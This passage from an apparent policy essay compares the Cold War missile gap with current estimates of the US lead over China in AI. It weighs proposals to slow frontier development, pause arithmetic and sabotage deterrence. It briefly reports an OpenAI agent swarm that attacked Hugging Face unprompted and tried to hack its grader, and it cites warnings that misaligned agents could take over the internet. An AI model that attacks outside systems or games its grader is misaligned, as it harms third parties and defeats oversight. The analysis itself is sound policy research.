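Analysts could show that the Soviets had few missiles only with pictures of every region where missiles might be. U-2s could not provide them, and their flights over the Soviet Union ended when Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August, the first fully successful CORONA satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together.

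The pictures did not settle the matter at once, because they were blurry and early flights left gaps. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and British, said the missile gap was a hoax. The June estimate still gave 50 to 100 launchers as its main figure. By September, satellites had ruled out many suspected sites and found others still under construction. The agencies then cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* calls "a sharp downward revision".

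Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, remembered the new estimate as exactly four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. *Are you really in a race?* repeats these figures and dates the discovery to June 1961. The later count of Soviet missiles was also four, but the declassified estimates show that the agencies were not yet that precise.

### How much the mistake caused

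*Are you really in a race?* argues that belief in the gap brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. Bird and Bird provide some support, writing that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes. But those successes, the ICBM test and Sputnik, were real, so even a perfect count of Soviet missiles would not have removed the shock of seeing the Soviets do both first.

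Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the episode for the CIA in 1968, concluded that the estimates "contributed to" the crisis but "did not cause it". He blamed the Soviet achievements and the public habit of comparing the most the Soviets could build with what the United States planned to build. The CIA had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison was unfair.

Kaplan puts more weight on the interests of the armed services. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, which meant more money for the Air Force and less for the Army and Navy. The services' estimates of the Soviet force matched these interests, with the Air Force's the highest and the Army's and Navy's the lowest. Kaplan also notes that the Air Force accepted every major proposal for protecting its bombers except underground shelters, which might have weakened its case for buying more planes.

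Service interests cannot explain the whole error. They can better explain why the estimates differed than why all of them were too high. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet in August 1960 its forecast for mid-1961 was more than 37 times the later count. The Army and Navy had strong reasons to give a low figure, but theirs was still more than 12 times that count. Kaplan himself says that CIA analysts shared the Air Force's beliefs about Soviet aims.

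The American build-up continued after officials knew there was no missile gap. The head of the Strategic Air Command, Thomas Power, had pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built, according to Gresham. The United States still built about 1,000, compared with 91 Soviet launchers in mid-1963. A force that large must have had causes besides belief in the gap, such as military doctrine, politics and fear of future Soviet growth. But that belief had helped to start programmes that were then hard to stop. It probably made the build-up faster and larger, though the evidence doesn't show by how much.

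On 21 October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric publicly corrected the error in a speech signalling that the United States knew it was ahead. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the speech humiliated Khrushchev just after he had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. It also describes the largest nuclear test in history, on 30 October, as a response to the speech. Such a test takes more than nine days to prepare, so the speech can at most have affected the decision to go ahead.

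American analysts then made the opposite mistake. In the 1960s they underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

Satellites could settle the question of the missile gap because ICBM launchers were large, fixed and hard to hide. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture won't show how capable the AI models inside are. Outsiders can test released models directly, which is a great advantage over the analysts of 1959, who had never seen a Soviet ICBM. But they can't test a developer's internal models or judge them from photographs.

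The Manhattan Project also had a clear finish, the first working bomb. The Strasbourg papers could end the fear of losing because they showed that Germany had no working reactor, and without one it could not produce a bomb within months. AI companies release one model after another, so a single discovery about a rival is unlikely to settle who is ahead for long.

In both historical cases, the main mistake was misjudging whether the rival was making a large effort at all. China is clearly making a large effort in AI, but people dispute its purpose and the size of the lead. A net assessment would also cover the rival's aims, and wrong assumptions about Soviet aims caused much of the error in the missile estimates.

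*Are you really in a race?* covers these cases because the fears were mistaken, so the cases cannot show how often such fears are wrong. The essay also mentions an opposite error. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after the war.

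## How beliefs about the lead enter AI decisions today

In 2026, Americans argued about whether their AI companies could risk slowing down. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

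In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to enforce this. One would make a company that had trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop future models. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones.

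Whether such a wait is too risky for the United States depends partly on its lead over China. People draw four conclusions from that lead: it gives time for safety work, it is too small to allow any delay, the United States should widen it first, and widening it could provoke an attack.

### A large lead as time for safety

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that AI development in democracies can slow only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. This is good policy only if extra time makes AI safer, the follower is as far behind as the leader thinks, and the leader uses the extra time for safety.

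Amodei argues that extra time would have helped little in 2023, because models were too weak to fail in the ways researchers most need to study. Current models do fail in those ways. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to, and tried to hack into the program that graded them. Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on alignment, or making AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

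But the delay that Amodei thinks would help most, a year or two, is longer than any of the main estimates of the lag published in 2026, so America's lead alone is too short to allow it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead is "nowhere near that long", Lifland concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he writes little about it in his second essay.

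In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei as answering that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and agrees. Lifland could accept this too, since a lead of several months is long enough for a 60-day wait, even if it is too short for a wait of years. The disagreement is about how much a few months would improve safety, which nobody has measured.

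There is also reason to doubt that a leader would use its lead to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and that the industry should not regulate itself. If all companies slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay in front, so outsiders have a reason to check how companies use the extra time. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators do this from inside the companies, with much the same access as employees.

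### A small lead as a reason not to wait

Opponents of a slowdown argue that Chinese companies are close enough to take the lead during any delay, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks the delay might reduce. Leavy (2026) takes this position in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei accepts part of this argument and rejects a complete pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He fears that if China had the best AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

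Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop, but thinks this argument leaves out most of the steps between a lead and domination. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and energy to build drones, and trained military units to use them. The advantage may also disappear with the next release. A one-month lead on a general leaderboard would therefore be a weak reason to skip safety work.

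A short lead could matter more in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs no factories. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, China's government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. With access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they usually did. An attacker with the same model and a few months' head start could have exploited some of those bugs.

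The small-lead argument also depends on the assumption that America would slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary but that no single company can risk starting one. The employees' letter makes the same point about countries. A small lead is then a reason to slow down together if each side can check whether the other is doing so, but it remains a reason to keep going if they can't.

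### Widening the lead before spending it

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May, puts American models "at least several months" ahead and argues that better enforcement of chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If America and China were nearly level, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures, and governments might hesitate to regulate. A large lead would give America time to set rules and a stronger position in negotiations with China. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, had already asked senators for "as large of a lead as possible" in testimony in December 2025 (Chhabra (2025)).

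The plan depends on four assumptions:

1. Tighter controls would widen the lead to 12 months or more.
2. The lead would widen before AI became too dangerous.
3. American companies would then give up part of the lead for safety.
4. China would be more willing to cooperate when it was further behind.

Some evidence suggests that controls could widen the lead. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips have 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But the United States already had about seven times China's computing power in 2026, and its models were still only several months ahead. Anthropic attributes the small lead to smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation. If that is right, stopping all three should widen the lead, but no government has yet managed to stop them.

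The timing is harder to defend. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet. That would be between March and September 2027, before the lead in Anthropic's scenario is due.

American companies would also probably not use the lead to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and China does not match that year's new models until 2029 or 2030. The scenario describes "breathing room" for setting rules, but no slowdown. Amodei's essays later in the year partly address this by proposing limits on how fast American companies may develop AI.

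Amodei's September essay asked Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to seek a safety agreement with Beijing. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised the essay. The measures that widen the lead may therefore make an agreement harder to reach. But that same month, according to Amodei, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This did not require a 12-month American lead, although Bessent might reply that the two governments were talking only because America was ahead at all.

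Lifland would reverse the order and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. Pausing first would use up part of the lead before anyone knows whether China will agree, so a failed negotiation would leave less time for safety work.

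### A growing lead as a provocation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival that seemed about to gain decisive power through AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat could keep the peace by giving each state a reason not to try for dominance.

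Bauschard draws a more worrying conclusion, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine. The report warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. A large American lead could therefore look to them like "a closing window".

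Even with that belief, Chinese leaders would have to know where to strike and expect the delay to be worth the retaliation. A larger lead strengthens the motive for sabotage but makes each attack less useful. If sabotage delayed American developers by six months, it would remove most of a seven-month lead but only a quarter of a 24-month one.

Anthropic presents a large lead as a deterrent and denies that the competition has a point at which one side wins for good. If Chinese leaders agree, they have no reason to see any moment as their last chance to act. But Anthropic also writes that AI could soon alter the balance of power among nations, which a Chinese official could reasonably read as a warning.

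Chinese leaders' beliefs about the lead matter more here than its true size, but there is little public evidence of what they believe. After the release of Mythos, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a fully automatic Gatling gun. Executives at Chinese AI companies have said they fear that a lack of chips will leave them further behind. Chhabra told senators that China's leadership knows where it is behind and is mobilising vast resources to catch up. These remarks, most of them selected by Anthropic, are evidence of alarm and effort, but they do not show that anyone in Beijing is considering an attack.

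### The arithmetic of a pause

The simplest case is a complete stop, in which American developers make no progress for 60 or 90 days, or about two or three months. Suppose both countries normally improve at the same speed, so that the catch-up time at the start equals the lag. If Chinese developers keep their pace, then:

catch-up time after the stop = lag before the stop − length of the stop

A follower that copies the leader's released models could do better or worse than this. It might copy faster during the stop, for example at twice the normal speed, though copying alone would not take it past the leader. Or it might always need the same time to copy a model, and then run out of new models to copy. The table shows how many more months the follower would need to catch up.

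| Lag before the stop | Follower keeps its pace (60 / 90 days) | Follower copies at double speed (60 / 90 days) | Follower copies with a fixed delay, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 4 |
| 7 months | 5 / 4 | 3 / 1 | 7 |
| 9 months | 7 / 6 | 5 / 3 | 9 |

An example explains the last column. Suppose a Chinese company matches every American model seven months after its release, and American developers stop for three months. When they resume, the Chinese company is still copying older models and needs only four more months to reach their level. But once it gets there, seven months after the stop began, it has nothing new to copy for three months, so the lead returns to seven months. A pause therefore doesn't reduce the lead over a pure copier in the long run, but it permanently reduces the lead over a company that does its own research, unless the leader later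 speeds up.

Published lags would be slow to show the loss, as they are with any change in the leader's speed. If the follower kept its pace, a seven-month lag would fall to four or five months only after the follower reached the level at which the Americans had stopped.

Amodei's waiting period is milder than a complete stop because researchers could keep using their older models. But it would apply again to each major new model, so the delays would add up. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model and find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. These estimates are uncertain and draw on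 the same forecasting group's work, so their agreement only weakly confirms them.

A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up most or all of a four-month lead. It would leave 2 to 3.5 months of a seven-month lead, and 4 to 5.5 months of a nine-month one. This assumes that Chinese developers do not also wait, and that without the delay they would have reached the same milestone four, seven or nine months after the Americans.

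An error in estimating the lag can easily change the decision. Suppose an official will accept a complete stop only if it leaves a lead of at least two months. If the official believes the lag is seven months when it is four, a 90-day stop will seem to leave a lead of four months but will leave only one. The opposite error would lead the official to reject a stop that would have left four months.

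The same rule shows how much a margin of error matters. It permits a 90-day stop if the lag is at least five months, and a 60-day stop if it is at least four. The illustrative estimate of Kimi K3's lag was five months, with an 80 percent chance that it was between three and seven. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is a 50 percent chance that the rule permits the 90-day stop and a 74 percent chance that it permits the 60-day stop. Brookings puts the Chinese lag at "several months or more", which is too vague to determine whether the rule permits either stop.

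Amodei's rule covers what companies do with new models internally, so it depends on the internal lead. Even an exact figure for the lead in released models would not be enough to apply it. If only one company waits, its lead over American competitors matters more than that over Chinese ones.

### Evidence from role-play

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which participants act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Races between the players tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust, and cybersecurity was crucial because a player's advantage could be stolen.

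Facilitators made these observations without a controlled experiment, so they cannot show how a player's beliefs about the size of the lead change that player's choices. The laboratory race run by Fernández Domingos and Han comes closer to testing this. Its players responded more clearly to an opponent's unsafe move than to being behind.

The employees' letter is also weak evidence about beliefs in a lead. Its signers were self-selected, and it gives no estimate of how far ahead anyone is. IFP, a Washington think tank, identifies three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. A person could accept all three whether they thought China was two months behind or nine months behind.

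### Evidence from recent decisions

Several companies have mentioned their rivals when changing their plans. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said two weeks earlier, before R1 came out, that it was about two weeks away. The date of o3-mini is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek sped up OpenAI's releases, though it may have sped up other products.

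In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic was dropping its 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep training, and outsiders cannot tell whether that or Kaplan's stated reason mattered more.

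Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This condition depends on how the other developer behaves, not on how far ahead or behind that developer is.

Companies have also slowed down while rivals were close. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It still released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic disclosed in November that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and promised not to use new frontier models for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training them.

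These steps are small compared with the lead. Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over six more generations of models, which he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days.

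Anthropic's restraint fits the theory that a leader slows down because it can do so without losing its lead. But the restraint also came after a serious incident, a public letter and months of criticism, any of which could explain it. OpenAI's pause followed directly from the incident and didn't require a change in the estimated lead.

In July 2026, Anthropic urged tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In May, it had called for tighter controls on the ground that America was very strong and could extend its lead. Its position on export controls was much the same in December 2025, before most of the disputed 2026 estimates appeared, so the estimates probably did not cause it.

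The government's own decisions are harder to trace to beliefs about the lead. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in foreign data centres. As of May, the Senate had not passed the bill. Most representatives evidently wanted to hold China back, but the vote doesn't show how far behind they thought China was, or whether a different estimate would have changed their minds.
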